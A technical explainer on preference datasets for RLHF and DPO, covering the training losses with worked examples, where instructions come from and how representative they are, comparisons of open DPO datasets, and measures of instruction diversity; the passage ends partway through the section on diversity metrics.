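# Preference datasets for RLHF and DPO: the diversity of instructions and the choice between human-written and model-generated responses

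## What a preference dataset contains and how training uses it

Developers first train a large language model on a huge collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any passage but doesn't reliably answer requests well, so developers train it further to make it an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In preference training, it learns from comparisons, each of which contains an instruction, two or more responses, and a record of which response is better. A preference dataset is a collection of these comparisons, and the two best-known ways to train on one are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).

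The usual reason for collecting comparisons, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparisons can also capture qualities that no program can check. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of what makes a story engaging, such as its creativity, pace and plot.

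### One record and three choices

An invented record might look like this.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Explain to a ten-year-old, in two sentences, why the sky is blue. |
| Chosen response | Sunlight is a mix of colours, and air bounces the blue part around much more than the red part. So blue light reaches your eyes from every bit of the sky. |
| Rejected response | The sky is blue because of Rayleigh scattering. Its intensity varies with the inverse fourth power of the wavelength. |

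Both responses are true, but the judge (the person or model that decides which response is better) preferred the one a child could follow. "Chosen" means only that the judge preferred that response to the other. Lambert notes that a model can learn from a well-labelled comparison even when all the responses to an instruction are right, or all are wrong.

The record doesn't identify who wrote the instruction, who wrote the responses, or who judged them. These can be three separate parties, and either a person or a model can write the responses or judge them. The common phrase "human preference data" is unclear about these roles, but it usually means that people judged responses that a model wrote.

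For example, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected data for InstructGPT, its influential early assistant. Most of the instructions came from customers trying out earlier models, and contractors wrote others. OpenAI's own models generated the responses, which a team of about 40 contractors then ranked. The contractors also wrote some responses, but those went into the SFT dataset.

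For NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues took instructions from two collections of real chatbot conversations and generated responses with 17 models, always pairing responses from two different models to the same instruction. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged the pairs, producing just over 40,000 comparisons. In UltraFeedback, another widely used dataset, GPT-4 judged the responses, so people contributed at most the instructions.

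### The same three choices as probabilities

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, write the separation down as a formula. With the letters slightly changed, it is:

P(x, y₁, y₂, c) = μ(x) · ν(y₁ | x) · ν(y₂ | x) · p(c | x, y₁, y₂)

Here x is an instruction drawn from the distribution μ, and y₁ and y₂ are two responses to x drawn from the distribution ν (the vertical bar means "given"). The label c is 1 if the judge prefers y₁ and −1 if the judge prefers y₂, and p is the probability of each label. When two different models write the responses, as in HelpSteer3-Preference, each response has its own ν. A developer can change any of these distributions without changing the others.

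Kim and colleagues argue that the uncertainty that persists as data grows is in p, because judges remain subjective and inconsistent however many verdicts one collects. The developer controls how instructions and responses are produced, they argue, and more data reduces the uncertainty about them. This argument is right but incomplete, because more samples from the instruction distribution μ only improve the estimate of μ itself. If users ask for things that μ almost never supplies, another million records will barely narrow the gap between the dataset and what users ask for. The same limit applies to kinds of response that the response distribution ν almost never supplies.

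### From labels to a reward model

Training needs some link between how good two responses are and which one the judge picks. The standard link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r(x, y) is the score, or reward, for response y to instruction x, and the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of one half of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the better response's probability to 0.73, and a lead of 3 raises it to 0.95. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from the theory of consumer choice. Suppose a judge perceives each response's true score plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. If the errors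 are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. Under this model, judges' choices are inconsistent, most of all when the two responses have similar scores.

A model that gives each response a single score cannot represent a group whose preferences run in a circle. Zeng and colleagues give an example with three judges and three responses. One judge ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂; another y₂, y₃, y₁; and the last y₁, y₂, y₃. Each judge is coherent, but as a group, two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁, so no set of scores can reproduce the group's preferences.

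In RLHF, developers use the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model, a network that reads an instruction and a response and outputs the score r. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. The loss for one preference pair, which training tries to make small, is:

reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the judge's verdict. Training averages this loss over the dataset. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change it, and a reward of 4 has no meaning by itself.

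Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per instruction. When they shuffled the pairs from all instructions together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one instruction in the same training step fixed this. A dataset's pair count can be misleading, because 36 pairs from one instruction carry much less information than 36 pairs from 36 instructions.

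Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn high scores. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives to response y, and π₀(y | x) for the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The goal is:

maximize the average of r(x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution of responses has moved from the reference model's. The positive number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

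### DPO and a worked example

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The RLHF goal above has an exact solution: the best possible π multiplies each reference probability π₀(y | x) by exp(r(x, y)/β) and then divides by a constant Z(x), so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

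Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But it depends on the instruction alone, so it is the same for the chosen and the rejected response, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

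Each logarithm, or log-ratio, records how much more or less likely a response has become since preference training began.

If β = 0.1 and the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −1, the model gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its original probability and the rejected response about 0.37 times. The margin inside σ is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3. The modelled probability that the chosen response wins is σ(0.3), about 0.57, and the loss is −log 0.57, about 0.55. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. Because β is small, the loss has fallen only modestly even though the chosen response is now about seven times as likely.

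The size of each update also depends on the pair. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by the probability the model assigns to the wrong ordering. In the example, that weight is about 0.43. A pair that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect.

The loss can fall even if the chosen response becomes less likely. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen response and −4 for the rejected one give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss, although both responses have become less likely.

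### Fresh responses and stored ones

RLHF uses the stored pairs only to train the reward model. The reinforcement learning stage needs instructions but no stored responses. Ouyang and colleagues used about 33,000 instructions for the reward model and a separate 31,000, without labels, for reinforcement learning. For each of these 31,000, the current model generated a new response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) made high-scoring behaviour more likely. A response that isn't in the dataset can therefore receive a high score. The instructions used in the two stages need not resemble each other.

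Ordinary DPO generates no responses during training, because its loss uses only y⁺ and y⁻, which are already in the dataset. It therefore takes much less compute and is much simpler to run, but it also ties the model more closely to the dataset's contents. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that if the source of responses could never have produced a particular excellent response, a step of DPO training leaves that response's probability unchanged. The theorem is an idealization, because a neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so changing the probability of one shifts the probabilities of others.

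A toy example that Zeng and colleagues reproduce shows how such a shift can go wrong. The reference model gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of one half each and y₃ a probability of zero. The dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ is preferred to y₂. RLHF moves all the probability to y₁, because the KL penalty rules out any response to which the reference model gives zero probability. DPO can reach its minimum by reducing the probability of y₂ to zero and splitting the total between y₁ and y₃, even though the dataset contains no evidence about y₃. The toy example and the theorem differ on whether the probability of a response absent from the dataset changes, but in both cases no comparison guides that probability.

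RLHF still depends on its stored responses, because the reward model learned from them and its scores for very different responses are extrapolations. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the KL penalty, which keeps the model near responses that the reward model can score accurately. The source of the responses therefore affects RLHF through the reward model's accuracy, while in DPO it directly determines which responses training makes more or less likely. Zeng and colleagues cite one comparison, on an early dataset of human preferences with GPT-4 as judge, in which the PPO model had a real but limited advantage, winning 42% of the time to the DPO model's 30%, with the rest ties. Developers can also run DPO in rounds with newly generated pairs, which raises the separate question of whether responses should come from the model being trained.

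### Where preference training sits

Recent open models use preference training as one stage among several. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute for AI's fully open family of models. Its reasoning models go through SFT, then DPO on deliberately contrasting pairs of responses, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks answers to mathematics or code problems where it can. Performance rose at each stage, and the team credits DPO with preparing the model for reinforcement learning.

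Developers can choose the order of the training stages. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes another open model family, for which reinforcement learning comes before DPO and a further alignment stage comes last. In the 70-billion-parameter version, reinforcement learning shortened the average chat response from 367 tokens to 253, and DPO then lengthened it to 495. Preference training can evidently change a model's style considerably, sometimes in unintended ways.

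### Human judges and model judges

People often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, even after a screening test and detailed instructions. Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement, 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But they collected three to five verdicts per comparison, kept the three closest to each other, and discarded comparisons where even those three differed widely. This filtering is sensible, but it also raises the reported agreement.

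Model judges are cheap. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, paid about $600 for 46,500 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo, or a little over a cent each. On a test set, the model agreed with the majority verdict of three people 60.5% of the time, nearly as often as a fourth person did (62.7%).

Agreement rates do not show the direction of the disagreements, however. *DSArena* (2026) compared human votes on data-analysis agents with the verdicts of three recent model judges, which matched the votes 66 to 67% of the time. The models gave more weight to statistical justification, while people gave more to visual clarity and presentation, and their rankings of the agents were only loosely similar. A model trained on preference data will learn the judges' consistent preferences, which, unlike random errors, do not average out as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues raise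 a related problem with GPT-4, which tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it.

### Rankings and ratings

A judge can compare responses with each other (a ranking) or score each one separately (a rating). Rankings often also record how strongly the judge prefers one response. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Training commonly reduces such a scale to a better-or-worse label. Lambert describes the usual way to turn ratings into pairs, which is to match the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one.

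The two methods often disagree. Bansal and colleagues collected both kinds of judgment from people for the same 500 pairs of responses and found that they conflicted on about 59%. Most of these conflicts were mild: in 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. Outright reversals made up about 14% of all pairs, but that was about a third of the pairs where both methods produced a winner. Conflicts were most common when the responses were close in quality, where judges seem to weigh accuracy, density or style differently depending on how they are asked.

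The feedback format also affects evaluation results. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on rankings and another on ratings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared these picks with responses from a fixed rival model, the ranking-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's picks won 39.2%. When people rated responses one by one, the rating-trained model's picks did very slightly better.

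Neither ratings nor rankings are better in general. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a reward model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher. One trained on rankings scored 92.7, and one that used both scored 93.7. Rankings call for caution when the judge is a model. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) altered weaker responses by adding irrelevant features that model judges tend to favor. This flipped about 35% of pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of those based on separate scores.

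## Where instructions come from and what makes them representative

The instructions in a preference dataset determine which situations the model gets feedback on, so developers want them to be representative. But a sample can only be representative of something in particular, and people use the word for at least four targets:

- what users ask, in the proportions in which they ask it
- the range of skills that the model should have
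- rare requests to which a bad response does serious harm
- the languages and groups of people that the model should serve

To match what users ask, the instruction distribution μ should equal the distribution of requests that the finished model will receive. Covering a set of skills, dangers or languages requires enough examples of each for the model to learn from, even if it is rare in real requests. A dataset of limited size usually can't meet both requirements.

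Suppose that 0.5% of logged requests are medical emergencies. A proportional sample of 60,000 instructions contains 300 of them, which have to cover strokes, overdoses, choking infants and every other kind of emergency. If the developer raises the number to 3,000 and keeps the total at 60,000, the dataset covers many more kinds of emergency. But emergencies now make up 5% of the data, so the sample no longer matches actual use. A proportional sample with 3,000 emergencies would need 600,000 instructions.

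Weighting can restore the original proportions. If each emergency counts as 0.1 of a record in the training loss and every other record counts as about 1.05, emergencies have the same average influence as in the faithful sample. Because that influence is spread over ten times as many cases, it depends less on the oddities of any one. But a developer who wants to minimize harm may prefer to keep emergencies overrepresented. If a mistake in an emergency does 100 times the harm of an ordinary mistake, and mistakes are equally common everywhere, emergencies account for about a third of the expected harm.

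Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, chose instructions to cover the qualities they wanted to train, rather than to match any record of what users ask. They listed 15 qualities, including candour, care with numbers and asking for clarification. A model marked which of these each candidate instruction could test, and they then drew 20,000 instructions to balance the 15 qualities.

Usage records are also a weak guide to the people a model should serve, because people poorly served by current assistants have less reason to use them. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that two preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, were instead built with users recruited for social and cultural diversity.

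### Requests differ from one product to another

Even the first target is hard to determine. *How2Everything* (2026) applied the rubric from an OpenAI report on ChatGPT conversations to two public chat logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M. Some of the shares it compared are below.

| Kind of request | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing or critiquing the user's text | 10.6% | 6.5% | 13.2% |
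| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Programming | 4.2% | 13.2% | 8.8% |
| Writing fiction | 1.4% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Questions about the model itself | 0.4% | 4.7% | 1.1% |

A developer who used WildChat to estimate what people ask ChatGPT would include health questions at about a fifth of their actual share, and fiction at four times its actual share. In the emergency example, a sample meant to match real use might therefore start with far too few emergency questions.

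People bring different requests to products other than ChatGPT. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied Microsoft's Bing Copilot, an assistant attached to a search engine, from April to September 2024. Simple lookups fell from 62.4% of its conversations to 49.2% during those months. In WildChat, over the period they studied, lookups fell from 32.2% to 16.6%. WildChat's users as a whole resembled Copilot's most active users, who bring more complex and professional tasks.

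The interface also affects the instructions people write. *Search Arena* (2025) describes 24,000 conversations with models that could search the web. The average prompt was about a tenth as long as in WildChat, and people came with different purposes, often to ask about current events or facts.

Use also changes over time. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months, and that the overall mix of uses shifted mainly because new users arrived with different habits. A sample that matched use when collected can therefore go out of date even if no existing user changes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replayed old conversations to predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. Recent ChatGPT conversations gave more accurate predictions than WildChat did, although WildChat still gave a rough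 idea of which failures would be more common.

### Why people wrote the instructions

Much of the difference between sources comes from why people wrote the instructions. The customers who wrote InstructGPT's instructions in 2022 often had real tasks, but they were also early adopters. Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 instructions per user, which kept a few heavy users from dominating the dataset. Open-ended text generation made up 45.6% of the customers' requests.

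The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), from the same period, also uses real questions, taken from Reddit posts in 18 forums on subjects such as cooking and law. Each of its roughly 385,000 comparisons pairs two comments that other people wrote in reply. People who post on a forum expect to wait for an answer and usually give some background, so their questions differ from those they would ask an assistant. Quick lookups and requests to edit a draft are probably scarce in SHP.

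Chat logs come closer to ordinary use of an assistant. WildChat contains conversations from people who agreed to have them published in exchange for free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The first release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, 46% of them in English, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). The expanded WildChat-4.8M runs to July 2025.

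Free access also attracted automated use. Hicke and Tomlinson found so many prompts repeating the same template, for tasks such as translation, that they excluded all data from September 2024 onwards. A developer who sampled those months at random could collect thousands of nearly identical prompts. Logs like WildChat also contain no comparisons between responses, so a developer has to add them.

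LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations from a demo of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two models. Many visitors come to test the models, which would explain why so many ask about the model itself. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) describes a newer Arena release with about 140,000 conversations from 2025 that visitors voted on.

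The French government runs a similar site to collect French-language requests and votes. *compar:IA* (2026) describes three open datasets from it, containing conversations, votes and reactions to single messages. Developers may use the responses from proprietary models and some open models for analysis and evaluation but not for training. They could still take the instructions and generate new responses.

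Paid workers and volunteers write instructions specifically for a dataset. For HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, crowdworkers held live conversations with the company's models and chose between two responses at a time, producing about 170,000 comparisons. The workers followed task instructions and didn't need to have a problem of their own to solve. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote both requests and replies. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that the 2023 dataset contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with more than 10,000 fully annotated conversation trees. Because volunteers decide for themselves whether to take part, they aren't necessarily representative of each language's speakers, even in a dataset that covers many languages.

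These older sets are still in use. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, relied on SHP and HH-RLHF for their main experiments.

A dataset's users can also affect what a model learns about disagreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares conversations from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment in which users made claims. The datasets differed in how often the claims were valid and how open the users seemed, and Chatbot Arena had the largest share of users with low openness. Training on such conversations gives a model more examples of people who resist correction.

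Models can also write instructions. Self-Instruct (2022) starts with 175 human-written tasks. A model is given a few of them as examples and generates new ones, and a filter discards those too similar to tasks already in the pool. The original run produced about 52,000 instructions. Magpie (2024) needs no starting tasks. It gives a chat model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues with a plausible user request. Both methods are cheap, but neither draws on requests from real users. The mix of instructions depends on the generating model and the filters, so requests that the model rarely generates will be rare in the dataset, even if users make them often.

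Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer line, which includes HelpSteer3-Preference, as the largest recent release of human preference data for models. Lambert also writes that much of the human work now goes into writing instructions, either to set the mix of topics or to challenge the strongest models. Instructions written to challenge models are deliberately harder than those in ordinary use.

### Matching the topics is not enough

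Suh and Chang's work suggests that if a source has too few health questions, adding more until the shares match leaves most of the difference in place. They took 50,000 English conversations from each of seven datasets, including two WildChat releases, two Arena collections and HH-RLHF. They deleted telltale marks such as privacy placeholders, hid the assistant's responses, and trained a classifier to name the source of each conversation. The classifier was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. HH-RLHF was the easiest to recognize, at 86%.

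For three pairs of datasets, they then selected subsets with similar lengths and the same proportions of topics, tasks and kinds of follow-up. The classifier's accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, where guessing gives 50%. So a developer who matches topic shares can get the right share of health questions but not the kinds that users ask. The experiment does not identify the remaining differences or test how much they matter in preference training.

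Earlier assistant responses add to the problem. In a test with three of the datasets, including these responses in the classifier's input raised its accuracy from 72.5% to 94.2%. The instruction in a preference dataset includes the conversation so far, so reusing a long conversation from 2022 also reuses the old model's replies. The new model then learns to continue from replies that it would probably never have given.

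A classifier can also help to select better-matched instructions. Suh and Chang trained one to tell conversations in a target dataset from those in a pool of other datasets. If s(x) is the estimated probability that conversation x belongs to the target, they sampled from the pool with probability proportional to:

w(x) = s(x) / (1 − s(x))

This ratio estimates, up to a constant factor, how much more common conversations like x are in the target than in the pool. A conversation with s = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with s = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25, so the sampler is 16 times as likely to draw the first.

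They used the selected conversations to train models that imitate users. For three of the seven targets, a model trained on a selected set predicted what the target's users wrote better than one trained on a random set twice the size. They did not try this for preference training. The method needs a sample of the target requests, which for a commercial assistant usually only the operator has, and reweighting the pool cannot recover a kind of request that is missing from it.

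### Five open preference datasets compared

Many open datasets combine several of these sources. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, examined five that developers often use for DPO:

- TuluDPO pools more than seven earlier collections, including UltraFeedback and WildChat.
- The ORPO mix gathers highly scored pairs from other open datasets. It shares its name with a training method.
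- UltraFeedback takes its instructions from existing task collections and benchmarks.
- HelpSteer, in this study, means HelpSteer2, whose instructions come mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.
- Code-Preference-Pairs matches working programs with versions into which its creator inserted bugs.

A Llama model with 70 billion parameters labelled every instruction by task, difficulty and quality. The team then trained two models on each dataset, one Llama and one Qwen. Both had already gone through SFT on the same data, and the team kept each model's DPO settings the same across datasets. The scores below are averages over 14 benchmarks.

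| | TuluDPO | ORPO mix | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Code-Preference-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 272,898 pairs | 44,218 pairs | over 60,000 instructions | 10,681 instructions | over 55,000 pairs |
| Information seeking | 38.3% | 37.6% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 16.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0% |
| Coding | 12.4% | 8.5% | 13.4% | 5.2% | 100% |
| Editing | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 0% |
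| Planning | 1.9% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Brainstorming | 2.1% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Role play | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 0% |
| Llama score (50.09 before DPO) | 53.96 | 52.09 | 51.39 | 50.44 | 50.16 |
| Qwen score (56.55 before DPO) | 59.56 | 58.52 | 58.39 | 57.02 | 58.11 |

Information seeking is the largest category in all four general datasets, while editing, planning, brainstorming and role play each make up roughly 1 to 6%. Requests to edit or critique text make up 10.6% of ChatGPT conversations, and mathematical calculations make up 3.0%. The two studies sort requests differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, TuluDPO and the ORPO mix look much more like a list of skills developers want than a sample of what people ask. The datasets also cover few languages. About 12% of TuluDPO is non-English, mainly French and German, and the other sets are 96 to 99% English.

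The labelling model rated more than 75% of the instructions "good" or "excellent" in every dataset except HelpSteer, where it rated 35% of them average or worse. Many of those lacked context or left the user's aim unclear, which makes responses to them harder to compare. But most of HelpSteer's instructions came from real users, who do write vague requests, so a strict quality filter makes the data less representative of real use. It also removes examples that teach a model when to ask a question and when to make a sensible guess.

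Djuhera and colleagues also scored both responses in each pair with a separate reward model. In the four general datasets, its scores matched the recorded preference on only 70 to 80% of pairs. Some pairs are near-ties and the reward model makes mistakes, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the label is wrong. The reward model also isn't fully independent of the datasets, because its training data included UltraFeedback. The mismatches were still useful for filtering, since removing those pairs raised the average score for all five datasets on both models. With TuluDPO, for example, the Llama score rose from 53.96 to 54.94.

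### What the comparison cannot separate

TuluDPO gave the best average on both models, but its instructions aren't necessarily the reason. The five datasets also differ in who wrote the responses, who judged them and how many pairs there are. Even with fixed training settings, a larger dataset means more updates. Training for these two models made one pass through each dataset with 128 pairs per update, which is about 2,100 updates for TuluDPO and, at one pair per instruction, only about 80 for HelpSteer. HelpSteer's small gain could come from its instructions, its labels or the short training run.

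Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of mathematics examples matters more than their share of the dataset. TuluDPO has a smaller share than the ORPO mix but more examples, about 46,000 compared with 13,000, and it scored higher on MATH, a set of competition problems. However, the ORPO mix scored higher for both models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, so this comparison doesn't settle whether the explanation is right.

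The results for code are clearer evidence that training on a narrow set of instructions can harm a model's other abilities. With Code-Preference-Pairs, the Llama model's score on the programming test HumanEval rose from 57.9 to 70.7, but its score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge fell from 55.0 to 45.1. The Qwen model improved similarly in programming without the loss in science, so the harm also depends on the model.

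### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues used their labels to build UltraMix from all five datasets. They started with instructions of good or excellent quality that were not very easy, and kept only pairs on which the reward model agreed with the recorded preference. They then dropped pairs whose chosen response had a low score, with a stricter cut-off for code, and removed duplicate instructions. This left about 170,000 pairs. The Llama model trained on UltraMix averaged 54.16, slightly above the one trained on TuluDPO, but did worse on programming, MATH and following precise instructions.

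The team concluded that the filters had removed useful kinds of tasks. They added 17,000 pairs, particularly in mathematics and code, which raised the average to 55.36. They then added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, accepting instructions of only average quality, and reached 56.04. The final UltraMix has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and gave the best average on all eight models they tested.

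The last gain may not come only from those 3,000 pairs. The published shares of each source imply that pairs from TuluDPO also replaced nearly 9,000 UltraFeedback pairs between the last two versions. The gain is therefore not strong evidence for restoring tasks that a quality filter removes.

Much of UltraMix's advantage over TuluDPO also comes from cleaner labels. Filtering out the pairs in TuluDPO whose labels conflict with the reward model's scores achieves about half of the improvement for Llama and over a third for Qwen. But applying only that filter to the combined pool gave a Llama average of 51.74, well below TuluDPO's, so cleaner labels evidently didn't make up for whatever else changed when the datasets were combined.

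The benchmark gains also call for some caution. Llama's largest improvement over TuluDPO was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that supplied some of UltraFeedback's instructions. Both TuluDPO and UltraMix contain UltraFeedback data, so the models may have trained on some of the test questions. Without TruthfulQA, the average improvement is still 1.7 points, down from 2.1.

UltraMix is also further from ordinary use than TuluDPO in several respects. Mathematics and coding together rise from 29% of the data in TuluDPO to 40% in UltraMix, while brainstorming falls from 2.1% to 1.5% and role play from 1.5% to 1.1%. Four of the 14 benchmarks test mathematics or code, but none tests the latter two, so no benchmark would directly measure the loss if a developer removed brainstorming and role play altogether.

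## How instruction diversity is measured and how much it helps

A dataset can have the right share of every topic and still repeat a few requests in different words, so developers also measure diversity, or how much the instructions differ from one another. Most measures count distinct word sequences, compare numerical representations of meaning, or count the topics and skills that the instructions involve. Researchers have mostly tested these measures on SFT data, which gives only indirect evidence about preference training.

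### Distinct word sequences

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, proposed a formula for the diversity of the instructions in a preference dataset:

d = r_unique × m^p

Here m is the number of instructions, and r_unique is the number of distinct n-grams (sequences of n consecutive tokens) divided by the total number of n-grams. An exponent p below 1 makes each extra instruction count for less than the one before. For HH-RLHF, n was 2 and p was 0.5, and a random sample of 12,000 instructions had a d of 18.86. Dividing 18.86 by the square root of 12,000 (about 109.5) gives an r_unique of about 0.172, so each distinct two-token sequence appeared about six times on average.

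This measure takes little compute and catches copied text, but it ignores meaning. "How do I boil an egg?" and "What's the best way to cook eggs in water?" share no two-word sequence, although they are requests for the same thing. "Write a function that sorts a list" and "Write a function that shuffles a list" share four of their six two-word sequences, although they require different programs.

Song and colleagues trained models on 24 subsets of HH-RLHF, each with 1,500 to 36,000 instructions, and found that performance rose almost linearly with d, their measure of instruction diversity. Performance fitted d much better than it fitted the number of instructions, m. This is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks. In random samples from a single source, d rises with m along one flattening curve, and performance also flattens as data grows, so many other flattening functions of m might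 have fitted equally well.

A better test changes d and keeps m fixed. The team started with 6,000 instructions and added 6,000 more, choosing candidates that shared few two-token sequences with existing ones. This raised d from 18.86 to 19.75, or r_unique from 0.172 to 0.180. Performance was 0.07 to 0.87 points higher than with 6,000 random additions in five of six settings, and 0.44 points lower in the other. The average gain was about 0.25 points. Doubling the instructions from 12,000 to 24,000 improved performance by about 0.9 points on average in the same settings, but also doubled the number of responses to judge. Since the selection raised d by only 5%, a method that raises it further might improve performance more.

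### Distances between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The two questions about eggs would probably have embeddings that are close together. A developer can measure the diversity of a set of instructions by how far apart their embeddings are, or by how well they cover a larger pool of instructions.

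The Vendi score, for example, estimates the effective number of distinct examples, as *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) describes it:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between every pair of examples, scaled to sum to one. Ten copies of the same instruction have a score of 1, and ten completely dissimilar instructions have a score of 10.

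Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested 11 existing diversity measures and a new one, NovelSum, in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*. They built 53 SFT datasets of 10,000 examples each, trained a Llama model on each, and had GPT-4 grade the models on two chat benchmarks. They repeated the experiment with a Qwen model on 25 datasets. Some of the correlations between measured diversity and performance are below.

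| Measure | What it captures | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type–token ratio | Share of distinct words | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Summed cosine distance | Distance between all pairs | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Distance to the most similar example | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score | Effective number of distinct examples | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Facility location | How well the selection represents the source pool | 0.77 | 0.08 |
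| Partition entropy | How evenly the selection covers clusters in the pool | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | Distance, weighted by closeness and density | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Vocabulary measures did not help. The embedding measures did better, but each has its own weakness. A sum of distances over all pairs depends mostly on the examples that are far apart, so two tight clusters of near-duplicates can score highly if the clusters are far from each other. Nearest-neighbour distance penalizes duplicates heavily and favours outliers. Measures of how well a selection represents the pool tend to undervalue examples that are unlike the rest. Embeddings also place mathematics and programming problems close together, even when a model would learn something different from each one.

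NovelSum tries to correct for these problems. It adds up a novelty score for each example x:

novelty(x) = Σ (1 / rank of z) × √density(z) × distance(x, z)

The sum runs over every other example z, and the nearest one has rank 1, so differences from close neighbours count most. The density term is larger where the pool is crowded, so small differences there, such as those between two algebra problems, count for more. Using the density itself instead of its square root cut the Llama correlation from 0.97 to 0.76.

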